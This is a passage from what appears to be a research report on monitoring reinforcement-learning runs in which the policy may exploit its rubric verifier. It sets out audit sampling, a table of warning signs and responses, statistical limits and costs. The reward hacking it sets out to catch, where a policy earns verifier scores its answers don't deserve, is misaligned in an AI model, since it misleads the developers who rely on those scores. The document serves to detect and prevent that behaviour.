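Before training, the developer audits 2,000 of the starting policy's responses and compares the audit scores with the verifier's. A response counts as overrated if the verifier's score exceeds the audit score by more than a cutoff, which the developer sets so that 5% of these responses are overrated. A sample of 435 responses at each later audit is then enough to detect a rise in the overrated share to 10%, even after correcting for ten comparisons.

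| Result | Action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length, item counts or entropy change by a quarter between audits | Read the 30 highest-scoring responses | Case reports support the signs; the threshold is a guess |
| The self-internalization gap widens twice running while the verifier's score rises | Audit at once | Mahmoud and colleagues tested the gap's peak as a stopping signal, but not this rule |
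| The overrated share is significantly above 5% | Read the overrated responses and run the log-reading agent | Wang and colleagues tested the agent on finished runs |
| The same happens at the next audit, but the audit score is still rising | Pause, retrain the verifier on the audited responses, and resume from before the rise | Reddy M and Karmakar tested retraining in single runs; going back to an earlier checkpoint is an inference |
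| The audit score is significantly below its peak at two audits running | Stop and keep the best checkpoint | Inference from runs in which the reference score rose and fell |
| Experts prefer the starting policy | Reject the checkpoint and revise the rubric | Mahmoud and colleagues found this kind of reversal with model judges, not experts |

Nobody has tested the plan as a whole, and it would miss small losses. If response scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two separate audits of 435 responses each is about 3.3 points. The plan would easily catch the 22-point fall in the science run in *Rubric Dropout*, but it would probably miss the 2-point fall in Mahmoud's medical run.

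Model grading costs about $1,050, including ten audits during training. If each expert comparison takes 15 minutes at $100 an hour, the 100 pairs add $2,500. Computing the gap at the start and at ten checkpoints requires the policy to generate about 13% more responses. Each of Mahmoud's main runs used 16 H100 processors for a day and a half, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 per processor-hour. Monitoring would cost about twice as much as a training run of that size. But the number of responses to audit doesn't depend on the size of the policy, so monitoring would be a much smaller share of the cost of a large run.
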